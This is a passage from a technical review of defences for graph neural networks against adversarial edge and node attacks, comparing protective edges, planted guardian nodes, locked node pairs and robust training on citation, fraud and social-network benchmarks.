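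In the hardest test on a sample of the OGBN-Arxiv citation network, metattack changed 20 per cent of the edges, and LLM4RGNN raised a GCN's accuracy from 34.0 to 69.2 per cent. Such gains come mostly from removing hostile edges, but ablation experiments show what the added edges contribute. Zhang and colleagues ran LLM4RGNN with and without its edge predictor. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did the same for De2GNN, a defence that adds edges to nodes with few connections.

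| Accuracy after metattack | Without added edges | With added edges | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4RGNN, Cora | 78.7 | 81.4 | 2.7 |
| LLM4RGNN, Citeseer | 71.1 | 74.1 | 3.1 |
| De2GNN, Cora, nodes with five or fewer edges | 71.8 | 74.9 | 3.1 |
| De2GNN, Citeseer, nodes with five or fewer edges | 69.2 | 70.8 | 1.6 |
| De2GNN, Pubmed, nodes with five or fewer edges | 82.7 | 84.9 | 2.2 |

The gains are modest but consistent. In De2GNN, leaving out the removal step instead lowered accuracy on Cora by 12.3 points.

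De2GNN, which doesn't need text, removes edges between dissimilar nodes, trains a GNN on the remaining graph, and finds nodes with few edges and confident predictions. It connects each of these nodes to the p nodes that the GNN most confidently assigns to the same class. The model also makes a prediction from a second graph, built from feature similarity alone, and learns how to weight the two predictions.

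Fang and colleagues tried values of p from 3 to 10 and found slightly better accuracy with fewer added neighbours. They suggest this is because the GNN's guesses contain errors, which is what we would expect from the rule for guessed labels. The selection rule may be another reason. Taken literally, it chooses the same p nodes for every target in a class, so with p = 3, only 21 nodes would supply all the new neighbours for Cora's seven classes. These nodes would have so many edges that a GCN would give each edge little weight. An attacker who changed the predictions for a few of these nodes could also affect many targets at once.

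*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) describes a different kind of addition called edge dithering, which randomly adds and removes edges in several copies of a graph and trains a model to combine the copies. *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?* (2025) uses a language model to generate new nodes and links them to similar ones, so its method belongs with defences that add nodes.

None of these experiments adds edges to a clean graph and then lets an attacker respond to them. Good accuracy on a repaired graph does not show how many further changes the graph would withstand.

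In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues attacked Pubmed using only edges that their language model would rate as relevant. With 10 per cent of edges changed, accuracy was 81.5 per cent for an ordinary GCN and 84.8 per cent with LLM4RGNN. The unrestricted attack had reduced the ordinary GCN's accuracy to 67.5 per cent, so the restriction made the attack much weaker. But this attacker tried only to keep hostile edges from being removed, not to manipulate the edge predictor.

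An attacker who controls a node's text might cause the predictor to connect that node to targets useful to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the text at random, accuracy varied by less than two points, but random changes are much easier to withstand than text written to deceive. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* proposes that attackers who know only part of a graph could also use language models to infer the missing edges before planning an attack.

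### Changed predictions and false relationships

On unattacked graphs, the measured changes in overall accuracy are small. For a GCN, LLM4RGNN changed accuracy from 84.3 to 84.1 per cent on Cora and from 85.6 to 86.2 per cent on Pubmed. De2GNN was 1.0 point less accurate than a GCN on Cora and 0.5 points less accurate on Pubmed, but 1.4 points more accurate on Citeseer. These figures include the effect of removing edges as well as adding them. Overall accuracy can also stay stable while individual predictions go from right to wrong, which matters more when each node is a customer or a patient.

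A defence can add more edges than the graph originally had. After metattack changed 20 per cent of the edges on Cora, LLM4RGNN added 9,878 edges to a network that originally had 5,429. On Pubmed, it added 97,057 to a network of about 44,000. Few of the edges added to Cora can be ones that the attacker had deleted, because 1,053 of the attacker's changes were additions and at most a few dozen were deletions. Even when the attacker had changed only 5 per cent of Cora's edges, LLM4RGNN added 9,362. Its predictor mostly connects papers that it rates as relevant to each other, whether or not one cites the other.

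Protective edges would be a serious problem in a database that people also use for other purposes. An invented citation misrepresents a paper, and an invented payment between two customers could lead an investigator to suspect an innocent person. An organisation would therefore need to keep protective edges in a separate copy that only the classifier uses, and mark them as artificial so that nobody reviewing a prediction mistakes them for evidence.

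Protective edges also make a prediction harder to change when it should change. If a criminal later takes over an honest account, the account's new connections to fraudsters may be real evidence of the takeover. The classifier will need more of these connections before it changes its prediction, just as it would need more hostile edges from an attacker.

### Why a protective edge may also need a lock

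If an attacker can delete a protective edge, adding that edge raises the number of changes needed to alter the prediction by at most one, because the attacker can delete it and then carry out the original attack. This holds for any model whose weights stay fixed. Under the averaging rule, a neighbour three times as strong as a hostile node would offset three hostile additions, but a single deletion removes that benefit unless the edge is locked.

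Adding several edges helps if the attacker can delete only a few. *AuditVotes* (2025), a certified defence, sets separate limits on how many edges an attacker may add and delete. With q protective edges and a limit of r deletions, at least q − r survive. The defender can then calculate their total effect in the worst case by counting only the weakest q − r edges.

Keeping protective edges in a private copy of the graph can have the same effect as locking them. A fraudster can close a real connection between two accounts, but cannot delete an edge that exists only in the classifier's copy without access to that copy. The fraudster can still add hostile edges through ordinary activity, so the defender has to estimate how many to expect and how strong they will be.

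## What do nodes planted by the defender contribute?

Nodes planted by the defender, or guardian nodes, give vulnerable nodes extra neighbours that support their predicted class. They can also distort what an attacker learns from the graph. In tests of ADGNN, a method built on this idea, guardians equal to 1 per cent of all nodes raised accuracy under attack by 6 to 8 percentage points on two citation networks, but only about one point on two much larger networks. ADGNN does not certify any prediction, and its tests do not include an attacker who knows which nodes are guardians.

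### Planting before the attack

Li, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, designed ADGNN for graphs that change over time. Defences that clean a graph after an attack have to guess what hostile connections look like, and attackers can change their strategy from one month to the next. ADGNN acts first. One round runs as follows:

1. The platform trains a GNN on the graph at time t and classifies the target nodes.
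2. It uses the trained model to choose features and edges for the guardians, and adds them to the graph.
3. Before time t + 1, ordinary users join, leave and change their connections.
4. In the same period, the attacker injects malicious nodes into the guarded graph.
5. At time t + 1, the platform retrains its GNN without the guardians and classifies the same targets again.

The defender can design a guardian's features to support the prediction, whereas a protective edge has to lead to an existing node that happens to support it. The attacker can still connect malicious nodes to any target, because guardians don't lock any part of the graph.

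### Spoiling an imitation model

Attackers who cannot see the platform's model often train an imitation of it, called a surrogate. They can collect user profiles as features, subscriptions as edges and public tags as labels. The first aim of ADGNN is to make this data misleading. Guardians connect to some of the labelled training nodes and lower the scores for those nodes' true classes. For example, if guardians that resemble spammers surround an honest account, the surrogate learns to associate spammer-like neighbours with honest accounts.

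A limited number of guardians cannot disturb every training node, so ADGNN ranks the nodes by their influence on the targets. The influence of a training node u is the change in the targets' scores if training gave u slightly more weight. Retraining the model for every node would take too long, so Li and colleagues estimate the change with an influence function:

I(u) = Σᵥ ‖ ∇Zᵥᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵤ ‖

The gradient ∇ℓᵤ describes how the training loss of u changes with the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse converts that gradient into an estimated change in the trained weights. Multiplying by ∇Zᵥ gives the resulting change in the scores of target v, and the sum covers all targets.

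On the three larger networks in their experiments, Li and colleagues calculated influence with a simpler model that uses only node features, so the ranking does not account for the connections through which much of a training node's influence might pass.

### Shielding the vulnerable targets

The second aim is to protect targets that an attacker could easily change. Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on a node's margin after an attack. If the node has n neighbours and a margin of m, and the attacker injects k malicious nodes, then for a GNN with L rounds of averaging

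margin after attack ≥ (n + 1)·m / [(n + 1 + k)·(k + 1)^(L−1)] − C

The node and its original neighbours make up n + 1 of the n + 1 + k inputs in the final round, so the k malicious nodes dilute their contribution. In each earlier round, the malicious nodes can dilute it by a further factor of up to k + 1. The constant C depends on the trained weights and accounts for the malicious nodes' own contribution.

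With two rounds and five malicious nodes, a node with four neighbours keeps one twelfth of its original margin before subtracting C, and a node with nine neighbours keeps one ninth. This amount grows in proportion to the original margin.

The bound is often too loose to certify a prediction. The scores are probabilities, so m is at most 1, and even one malicious node reduces the first term to less than 0.5 in a model with two rounds. If C is 0.5 or more, the bound can never show that a prediction is safe. The proof also removes the model's non-linear steps. Because C does not depend on the malicious nodes' features, the bound can hold only if those features are limited in size.

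Li and colleagues use the bound to rank targets by vulnerability:

E(v) = −log(c·m + b) / log(n + 1)

Here c and b are constants, and m is the margin of the predicted class, because the platform doesn't know the true class. With c = 1 and b = 0, a target with a margin of 0.2 and three neighbours scores 1.16, while one with a margin of 0.8 and fifteen neighbours scores 0.08, so the first would count about fourteen times as much. Fang and colleagues observe that existing defences also do worse on nodes with few connections, which gives some independent support for including the number of neighbours.

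A guardian has to support a node's prediction to protect that node, because a neutral neighbour doesn't help under the averaging rule for added edges.

### The objective and the search

ADGNN combines the two aims by choosing guardians that maximize

(1 − λ)·Σᵤ Î(u)·σ(−Δzᵤ) + λ·Σᵥ Ê(v)·[σ(Δzᵥ) + log(Δnᵥ + 1)]

The first sum covers training nodes u, where Δzᵤ is the change the guardians cause in the score for u's true class. The second sum covers targets v, where Δzᵥ is the change in the score for v's predicted class and Δnᵥ is the number of new neighbours. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Î and Ê are the influence and vulnerability scores, scaled to sum to one, and λ balances misleading attackers against shielding targets. The platform limits the number of guardians and the number of edges each may have.

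The formula weights new neighbours heavily. A target's score can rise by at most 1, which raises σ from 0.5 to 0.73, a gain of 0.23, whereas the first new neighbour adds log 2, or 0.69. A guardian that lowers the target's score could therefore still increase the objective. The search partly compensates by favouring guardians that resemble the targets they connect to, but an objective based on the total support for each prediction would follow the averaging rule more closely.

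Trying every design is impossible. On a network of 716,847 Yelp users, 7,168 guardians have more than five billion possible edges to existing users, before any choice of features. Li and colleagues use a greedy search based on gradients:

1. Add the guardians with no edges and with all features set to zero.
2. Select a subset of influential training nodes to disturb.
3. Draw a sample of possible guardian edges.
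4. Treat the edges and features as continuous values, and adjust them slightly in the direction that increases the objective.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. For each guardian, keep the edges with the highest values up to the limit, and bring its features within the allowed range.

Steps 2 and 3 make the search fast enough. Step 2 is meant to choose training nodes that are influential and different from one another, but the printed diversity formula gives a higher value to a node that is closer to one already chosen. Summing over all training nodes instead of only the chosen ones would reward a selection that represents the whole set, which may be what Li and colleagues intended. Step 3 favours edges from guardians to dissimilar training nodes and to similar targets, especially those with few neighbours.

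Selecting training nodes cut the time needed to plant guardians from 2,082 to 872 seconds on the DBLP citation network, and from about seven hours to two on Yelp. Accuracy was also slightly higher, probably because the guardians concentrated on fewer training nodes. Without edge sampling, the search ran out of memory on both networks.

### Accuracy with and without guardians

Li and colleagues tested ADGNN on two citation networks, a network of Yelp users and a network of Amazon products, each at ten points in time. They used half of the nodes for training and a tenth for validation. At each point, the targets were a random tenth of the remaining nodes, or about 4 per cent of all nodes. The attacker and the defender could each add nodes equal to 1 per cent of the network, and each added node could have no more edges than the network's average.

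The three attacks were metattack; PRBCD, which samples possible edges so that it can handle large graphs; and TDGIA, which Zou, Zheng and colleagues designed specifically for injecting nodes (*TDGIA*, 2021). The platform's model was RoLAND, a GNN for graphs that change over time. The last two rows of the table combine guardians with GNAT and GNN-Jaccard, which clean the graph after an attack.

| Accuracy in per cent, without → with guardians | Cora | DBLP | Yelp | Products |
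|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the network | 2,708 | 28,085 | 716,847 | 1,569,960 |
| Guardians | 27 | 281 | 7,168 | 15,700 |
| RoLAND, metattack | 76.8 → 83.7 | 52.5 → 60.3 | 51.3 → 52.9 | 23.2 → 24.2 |
| RoLAND, TDGIA | 76.1 → 83.9 | 51.3 → 59.3 | 51.8 → 53.4 | 23.2 → 23.9 |
| RoLAND, PRBCD | 77.2 → 83.3 | 51.1 → 58.1 | 51.8 → 53.1 | 23.1 → 23.8 |
| GNAT, PRBCD | 82.8 → 84.1 | 56.5 → 59.2 | 52.2 → 53.3 | 23.7 → 23.9 |
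| GNN-Jaccard, PRBCD | 79.0 → 83.6 | 55.4 → 58.9 | 51.2 → 53.2 | 23.4 → 24.0 |

The gains on Cora and DBLP are well above the variation between runs. On Yelp, they are smaller than the reported standard deviations of almost two points, and on Products they are about the same size as the deviations. Each figure averages only three runs. Results were better with guardians than without in all twelve comparisons that used RoLAND, so the small gains probably aren't all due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

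Guardians also improved every existing defence they were combined with, but the benefits overlap. Under PRBCD, adding GNAT to a platform that already had guardians raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The main results don't include accuracy without an attack, so they don't show how much of the damage the guardians prevented.

The budgets also favour the defender. Guardians make up 1 per cent of nodes and targets about 4 per cent, so if every guardian edge led to a target, each target would gain, on average, a quarter as many neighbours as a typical node has. A platform that had to protect every node with the same guardians could add only a hundredth as many per node. Li and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising on DBLP and Yelp as they increased the guardians from 1 to 5 per cent of nodes, but they gave the defender the list of targets. Tao and colleagues did the same when they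 tested locked nodes.

### Why mislead an attacker who already has the model?

When Li and colleagues varied λ on DBLP and Yelp under PRBCD, guardians designed both to mislead attackers and to shield targets gave higher accuracy than guardians designed to do only one. This is surprising because misleading attackers should contribute little in these experiments. The attackers have full access to the platform's trained model, so they don't need a surrogate, and the platform trained that model before planting the guardians, so the guardians can't have corrupted it.

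A possible explanation is that the guardians interfere with the attacker's objective as well as its model. Li and colleagues describe a common attack that tries to increase the model's error on the *training* nodes, assuming that errors on the targets will follow. The guardians have already increased that error, so an attacker who measures progress on the guarded graph gets misleading feedback about which malicious edges work, even with an exact copy of the model.

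The platform also removes the guardians before retraining, so it retrains on a different graph from the one the attacker sees. Both effects depend on the attacker treating guardians as ordinary nodes. Full access to the model does not include knowledge of this procedure, but an attacker who knew it could leave out the guardians and plan against the graph that the platform will use.

Li and colleagues argue that a defence that holds against attackers with full access should also hold against weaker ones. That is reasonable for the method as a whole, but the first aim remains untested against the attackers it was designed for, because the main experiments don't measure how accurate a surrogate trained on the guarded graph would be.

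Some newer attacks don't use a surrogate, so guardians have none to mislead. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) describes an attack that designs malicious nodes by querying the platform's model. *PEANUT* (2026) needs access to the numerical summaries that the model computes for each node, but does no training.

A platform can also make its model harder to imitate without having to plant nodes. An attacker who wants a complete copy has to query the model about many different kinds of node, so *ADAGE* (2025) distorts the answers more as the queries continue. This leaves the graph unchanged, but it would not stop an attacker who collects labels from public tags.

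### Does the defence damage the platform's own model?

Guardians that mislead a surrogate could also mislead the platform's model, since both learn from the same training nodes. Li and colleagues avoid this by removing every guardian before retraining.

A model's accuracy can fall or rise when planted nodes stay in the graph. In *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy*, Mostafiz, Karim and Bertino (2025) study a related defence, which adds nodes to stop attackers from inferring connections from a model's predictions. On the Citeseer citation network, adding 20 nodes, less than 1 per cent of the network, lowered one GNN's accuracy from 68.7 to 58.4 per cent. On Cora, accuracy rose from 78.7 to 81.0 per cent with ten added nodes. A platform that kept its guardians would therefore have to check its own accuracy each time.

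The procedure removes the guardians but does not specify whether they return when the platform classifies the targets, and either choice creates a problem for the shield. If they stay out, the targets lose their extra neighbours, and the second aim can work only by misdirecting the attack. Suppose a target's inputs total 4 and two guardians raise the total to 6. An attacker whose malicious nodes each score −1 would expect to need six of them to bring the total to zero, and might choose an easier target. But four would be enough once the guardians were gone. If the guardians return, the targets keep their support, but the model has to classify a graph containing nodes it was not trained on.

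For shielding, a platform could therefore keep guardians in the graph at prediction time and leave out those designed to disturb training nodes. The published comparison of λ doesn't show how well that would work, because it doesn't separate the guardians' effect on the attacker's planning from the support they give at prediction time.

### Can the attacker recognise or remove a guardian?

ADGNN does little to hide its guardians. Each has no more edges than the average node, and its features stay between −B and B, where B is the largest absolute value of any feature in the graph. On Cora, every feature is 0 or 1, but this rule would allow values from −1 to 1, and a guardian with a negative or fractional value would be obvious.

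Research on malicious nodes suggests that even less obvious guardians may stand out. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) applied standard anomaly detectors to nodes that the G-NIA attack had added to a large product network. The detectors found 98 per cent of them, and 91 per cent when the attack was designed to match its nodes to their neighbours. ADGNN also optimizes features and edges for their effect on the model, so its guardians may be similarly unusual, although the paper did not test any. The edges that disturb training nodes join dissimilar nodes by design, the pattern many graph-cleaning defences look for. An attacker could use one of those defences to clean the data before training a surrogate.

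Tao and colleagues also developed a way to disguise injected nodes. They train a second model to tell these nodes from real ones by their features and surroundings, and the attack adjusts the nodes until that model can't do so reliably. A platform could disguise guardians in the same way, though this would probably make them less effective, since there would be fewer designs to choose from.

Disguising the planted nodes better may not be enough if the attacker adapts. Mostafiz and colleagues trained their simulated attacker only once, because an attacker who retrained after every change to the planted nodes could always respond.

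An attacker can undo the first aim just by deleting suspected guardians from their own copy of the graph. Undoing the shield is harder, because an attacker who can only inject nodes can't control the guardians' real connections. But attackers sometimes own the target, as in Li and colleagues' example of a spammer who opens extra accounts to make the main one look normal. If the platform lets users block followers, the spammer could block the guardians.

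The platform has to display guardians publicly if they are meant to mislead a surrogate, because they work only if attackers find them when collecting data. A guardian that only shields a target can stay in a private copy of the graph, as a protective edge can. On Yelp, a public version would add more than 7,000 invented users, each with up to about 19 connections, and honest users would see them too.

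## What do these defences assume about the attacker?

Locks protect a prediction only if someone can enforce them, and the published certificates also assume that attackers don't change node features. Locks, protective edges and guardian nodes all work best on a graph that starts with no adversarial edges, because each can make an existing error permanent. The certificates for locks hold even if the attacker knows where the locks are, but the accuracy tests probably don't account for such an attacker.

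| Condition | Locked pairs or nodes | Protective edges | Guardian nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can stop attackers from changing chosen connections | Always needed | Needed if attackers could delete the new edges | Needed if attackers could cut the guardians' edges |
| The graph contains no hostile edges at the start | Needed | Needed, unless the method removes them first | Needed |
| Features and trained weights stay the same | Needed for the certificate | Needed for any certificate | No certificate exists |
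| Attackers don't know about the defence | Not needed for the certificate | Untested | Needed to mislead attackers |

### Who can enforce a lock?

Tao and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a defender can protect part of the data. They propose a filter that blocks connections between specific nodes, and suggest credit scoring as an application. Such a filter can prevent a new edge but cannot preserve an existing one if a person ends the relationship. To lock an existing edge, the operator also has to keep a record of it for the classifier to use after the relationship ends.

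In a citation network, most protected pairs of existing papers would stay the same even without protection, because a published paper does not gain or lose references. An attacker could change those pairs only by tampering with the database. But an operator who can check 79,000 pairs against a trusted copy can just as easily check the whole graph, and so does not need to choose which pairs to protect. An immune budget therefore makes sense only where protecting each pair takes additional resources.

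A social network can refuse a friend request, but it cannot make two people stay friends. A bank's customers cannot delete past payments, so existing edges are safe, but the bank can refuse new payments only if they pass through its own systems. It also cannot easily stop money from reaching the same recipient through a third account, and the random walk in π-PPNP would follow that route too. Locks may be easiest to enforce on a company's internal network, because firewalls already block traffic between chosen machines.

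Refusing connections also affects honest users. If they formed new connections evenly across all pairs, locking 1 per cent of pairs would block about 1 per cent of those connections. The real share is probably higher, because every lock in the experiments starts at a well-connected node, and such nodes tend to attract new connections. The algorithm also favours pairs whose connection would change predictions most, so blocking a genuine connection between such a pair may remove evidence needed to classify nodes correctly.

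### Locks also preserve hostile edges

The mask cancels changes to the defender's starting graph. If an attacker had already added an edge to that graph, the mask preserves it like any other.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, Ai, Zhu and colleagues assume the opposite, that the defender has only the altered graph and does not know what the attacker did. Their example is a recommendation system in which fraudulent users cannot edit anyone else's profile, but create edges by buying the same products as other people or posting manipulated ratings. Fraudsters can do this from the day they open an account, so the defender may never have a clean graph to protect.

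AdvImmune can even protect an edge that the attacker added. In the earlier example with four accounts, suppose the fraudster t connected to the honest account b before the defender prepared the graph. The model now classifies t as honest, by a margin of 0.57, and the certificate protects that prediction. If the only permitted change is to remove the edge, the simulated attack removes it, because the model would then correctly classify t as a fraudster. AdvImmune therefore locks the edge, which raises the worst-case margin for the wrong answer from −2 to 0.57 and certifies t as honest.

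This happens because the calculation counts any change of prediction as an attack, even when the edit that caused it repairs the graph. RoboGNN defines margins for the true class, which avoids this problem, but only for nodes whose labels the defender knows.

A defender could clean the graph before locking it, but the two steps may conflict. Many of the edges that AdvImmune locks join dissimilar papers, as edges added by attackers often do, so a cleaning tool that relies on similarity would remove them. With only a few dozen locked edges, someone could check each one by hand.

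Protective edges and guardians can likewise reinforce a mistake if the defender chooses them to support predicted classes.

### Changes to features and weights

Locking every pair does not stop users from editing their own profiles. In the unattacked example, the margin of t is 0.667 times its own score plus 1.333 from its accomplice. If t changes its features so that its own score falls from 1 to −3, the margin falls from 2 to −0.67, and the prediction changes even though no edge has changed.

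The certificate also applies only to one set of trained weights, so the defender must recalculate it whenever the model is retrained. An attacker may be able to influence training without changing anything that a pair lock protects. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor attack, which trains a model to respond to a hidden trigger that the attacker can use later. The attacker can add triggers but cannot remove or alter existing nodes and edges. Locking nodes would prevent new trigger nodes from connecting to them, but the certificate would not cover weights that the attacker had already corrupted through other parts of the graph.

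Guardian nodes depend less on fixed weights because the platform retrains its model anyway, but retraining also means nobody can calculate in advance what the new model will predict.

### Does the attacker respond to the locks?

The 2023 certificate by Tao and colleagues already covers an attacker who knows which parts of the graph are immunized, because they compute the worst-case graph with the immunization in place.

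In the accuracy tests, by contrast, Tao and colleagues chose the locked pairs, kept them unchanged, and measured accuracy under metattack and under the worst-case attack from the certification method. They do not say whether metattack avoided the locked pairs or used part of its budget on changes that the mask cancelled.

This matters because a cancelled change costs the attacker budget without doing any damage. Let A′ be an attack planned without regard to the locks. After the mask cancels some of its changes, the remaining changes are still a permitted attack on the locked graph, so

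m(t) on A + A′ ∘ M ≥ min over Q_M of m(t)

The left side is the margin that a test with a fixed attack measures, and the right side is the worst-case margin after the attacker has responded. Such a test can therefore overstate how well locks work, but not understate it.

The difference can be large. In the averaging example with fifty interchangeable hostile nodes, locking only the two connections the attacker had planned completely defeats a fixed attack, but an attacker who responds can use two others.

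The certification attack does not seem to have been adapted to the locks. On Reddit, it lowered accuracy from 90.1 to 63.1 per cent without locks, but only to 89.8 per cent with 5 per cent of pairs locked. If the starting share of certified nodes was close to that of 2021, nearly half of the posts still had no certificate. For each of those posts, some permitted attack changes the prediction without touching a locked pair. There may be no single attacked graph that changes all of these predictions, but an attack planned around the locks would probably have lowered accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points.

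An attacker who knows the mask can easily adapt an attack to it. Policy iteration can treat locked pairs as fixed edges and choose the highest-scoring pairs from the rest. A gradient-based attack such as metattack can multiply the gradient for each pair by its mask entry, so that locked pairs score zero. Both attacks then use their whole budget on the best unlocked pairs.

Whether an attacker can learn the mask depends on how the defender enforces it. If the platform refuses a connection, the attacker learns that it is locked. If the platform accepts the connection but leaves it out of the classifier's copy of the graph, the attacker may never find out and may waste many changes. This secrecy could help in practice, but it is not part of the guarantee.

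Honest users also change the graph after the defender has prepared it. The certificate covers only the attacker's permitted changes, so a few genuine new connections could use up a small worst-case margin before any attack begins. The defender can recalculate the certificate regularly or increase the attack budget to allow for honest changes, though a larger budget would leave fewer nodes certified.

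### When a prediction ought to change

A guarantee that a prediction stays the same is useful only while the prediction is right. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that the changes attackers are commonly allowed to make to a graph often alter the class a node most likely belongs to. A classifier that keeps its original answer is then wrong, an error they call over-robustness.

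This is hard to measure on a real network because nobody knows exactly how the labels and edges arose. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. They connected two nodes of the same class with a probability of 0.63 per cent and two nodes of different classes with a probability of 0.15 per cent, to match the number of each kind of edge per node in the Cora citation network. They drew the features of the two classes from overlapping normal distributions with centres K standard deviations apart.

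Because they knew these rules, Gosch and colleagues could calculate the most likely class of any node from its features, its edges and the known labels. A classifier that always picks this class is called Bayes-optimal, and no other classifier can be more accurate on average. For each value of K they generated ten graphs, and on each graph they tested 1,000 new nodes, one at a time. They connected each new node to nodes of the other class and checked whether its most likely class had changed.

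| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Most likely class changes after 1 added edge | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After 2 added edges | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| After 4 added edges | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| After as many added edges as the node already had | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
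| After two more than that | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The edge probabilities explain why so few changes are enough. An edge is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes (0.63 / 0.15), so each neighbour from a class multiplies the odds of that class by 4.2. If a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, its edges give odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of its own class. Two more neighbours from the other class make the odds even, and a third makes the other class more likely.

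Features can outweigh this. In the same model, they add K²/2 to the log-odds on average, while each edge adds log 4.2, or about 1.44. The features are worth about a third of an edge at K = 1 and nearly nine edges at K = 5. The objection applies most strongly to nodes with few edges and uninformative features, which are also the nodes a defender would most want to protect.

Gosch and colleagues then measured how much of the robustness of ordinary GNNs was over-robustness. For each prediction, they counted the changes it withstood, relative to the node's number of edges, and calculated the share that came after the most likely class had changed. For a graph convolutional network at K = 0.5, with as many changes allowed as the node had edges, the share was 30.3 per cent. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels over the graph, reduced the share to 20.9 per cent with no loss of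 accuracy. These figures come from a deliberately weak attack that connects nodes with similar features. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share without label propagation was 11.4 per cent.

On the real Cora-ML network, half of the papers with a single edge kept their predicted class after more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but cannot confirm this without knowing the true rules.

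The Bayes-optimal classifier treats every edge as a product of the normal process, including those an attacker adds. The results therefore do not mean that a fraudster becomes honest by connecting to honest accounts. Keeping the original prediction is correct if the class is fixed, as a paper's subject is, but may be wrong if the new edges are genuine, for example because a criminal has taken over an account. The graph alone may not show which is the case.

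How this affects a lock depends on what the lock does. If a platform prevents two people from connecting, no relationship forms there that could be evidence of a change. If they connect and the platform only hides the edge from the classifier, a larger worst-case margin may be partly over-robustness.

This objection applies less to AdvImmune's published certificates than to some others, because nodes with six or fewer edges have no attack budget of their own. The randomized smoothing certificate on Cora covers any 15 edge changes, even though papers there have about four edges on average. The prediction may be one that should have changed in many of the altered graphs it covers.

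Protective edges produce over-robustness more directly. Suppose a node has uninformative features, three neighbours from its own class and one from the other. A simple model scores the node by subtracting the number of other-class neighbours from the number of own-class neighbours, which gives 2. The defender then adds two protective neighbours from the node's own class, raising the score to 4. If the node later forms three genuine connections to the other class, its genuine neighbours favour that class by four to three, but the score is still positive, at 1, so the model's prediction does not change. Guardian nodes have the same effect if they stay in the graph when the model makes its prediction.

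Gosch and colleagues prove that a model can, in principle, have maximum accuracy and be free of both kinds of error. They also find that models rank in the same order under strong attacks whether or not changes of class are counted. Comparisons between models may therefore hold even when the measured robustness is too high.

### Can real attackers rewrite edges?

Many tests give attackers more control than they are likely to have. Like Tao and colleagues, *AuditVotes* assumes an attacker who knows the whole graph, all the features and the classifier. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* argues, as Choi and colleagues do, that attackers can open new accounts more easily than they can alter existing connections.

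Some recent work on attacks and defences uses narrower rules:

- *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) lets the attacker redirect payments to new recipients but not change who sent them. The attacker can still redirect any payment in the graph, and the paper concedes that real criminals may not have such knowledge or control.
- In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the attacker controls a few compromised machines. These can contact other machines at random, with legitimate or malicious traffic, and can bring new machines into the graph. The attacker cannot edit the graph's features or see the detector's predictions.
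- *Blackknife* (2026) studies graphs with several types of node. The attacker sees only the target, its direct neighbours and the edges between them, and gets no information from the model. It can add or remove only edges between the target and certain other types of node.

Defending against a stronger attacker than necessary covers the weaker one only if the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. This choice is usually considered cautious, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* makes that argument for its own setting. AdvImmune's certificate assumes an attacker who can change connections between strangers but cannot open an account, so it does not cover attacks that use new accounts, which are the easiest kind on many platforms.

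Assuming an unrealistically powerful attacker also wastes locks. Someone with five accounts in a network the size of Cora-ML controls only those accounts' outgoing connections, which make up about 14,000 ordered pairs, or 0.2 per cent of the total. AdvImmune guards against changes at every node with at least seven edges, so many of its locks may block changes that this attacker could never make. The defender can certify against a narrower attacker by marking only those 14,000 pairs as fragile, but would need to know which five accounts to suspect, and could then investigate them instead.

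As of October 2026, nobody appears to have reported using protective edges, guardian nodes or locks chosen by AdvImmune in a live system. This is not unusual for GNN research, and Bahi notes that the designs that lead public benchmarks are seldom deployed. There are therefore no published figures for how many genuine connections a filter would refuse, or how quickly attackers would get around it.

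## How do they compare with defences built into the model?

Defences built into the model need no control over the graph, and they can handle accounts opened after the defender has finished preparing. Locks leave predictions on the clean graph unchanged and come with certificates, which most model-side defences lack. In accuracy tests under metattack, locking 5 per cent of nodes did about as well as, or better than, GNNGuard, the strongest model-side defence in the comparison. Locking node pairs did worse. These tests probably overstate how well both kinds of defence work, because the attacks were not adapted to them.

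### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks only at the graph it is given. For a node with a margin m_c over each rival class c, the usual cross-entropy loss is

loss = log(1 + Σ_c e^(−m_c))

Robust training, which Bojchevski and Günnemann designed for models like π-PPNP, puts the worst-case margins into the same formula. It repeatedly finds the most damaging permitted graph and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on that graph. In the earlier four-account example, the fraudster t has a margin of 2 on the clean graph and −0.57 after the attack. The ordinary loss for t is 0.13, so ordinary training would hardly change anything, but the robust loss is 1.02, so robust training pushes the scores of t and its accomplice further towards fraud.

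This version is called robust cross-entropy (RCE). The hinge version, CEM, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for every worst-case margin below a chosen threshold. In every test by Tao and colleagues, both versions lowered accuracy on clean graphs, by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

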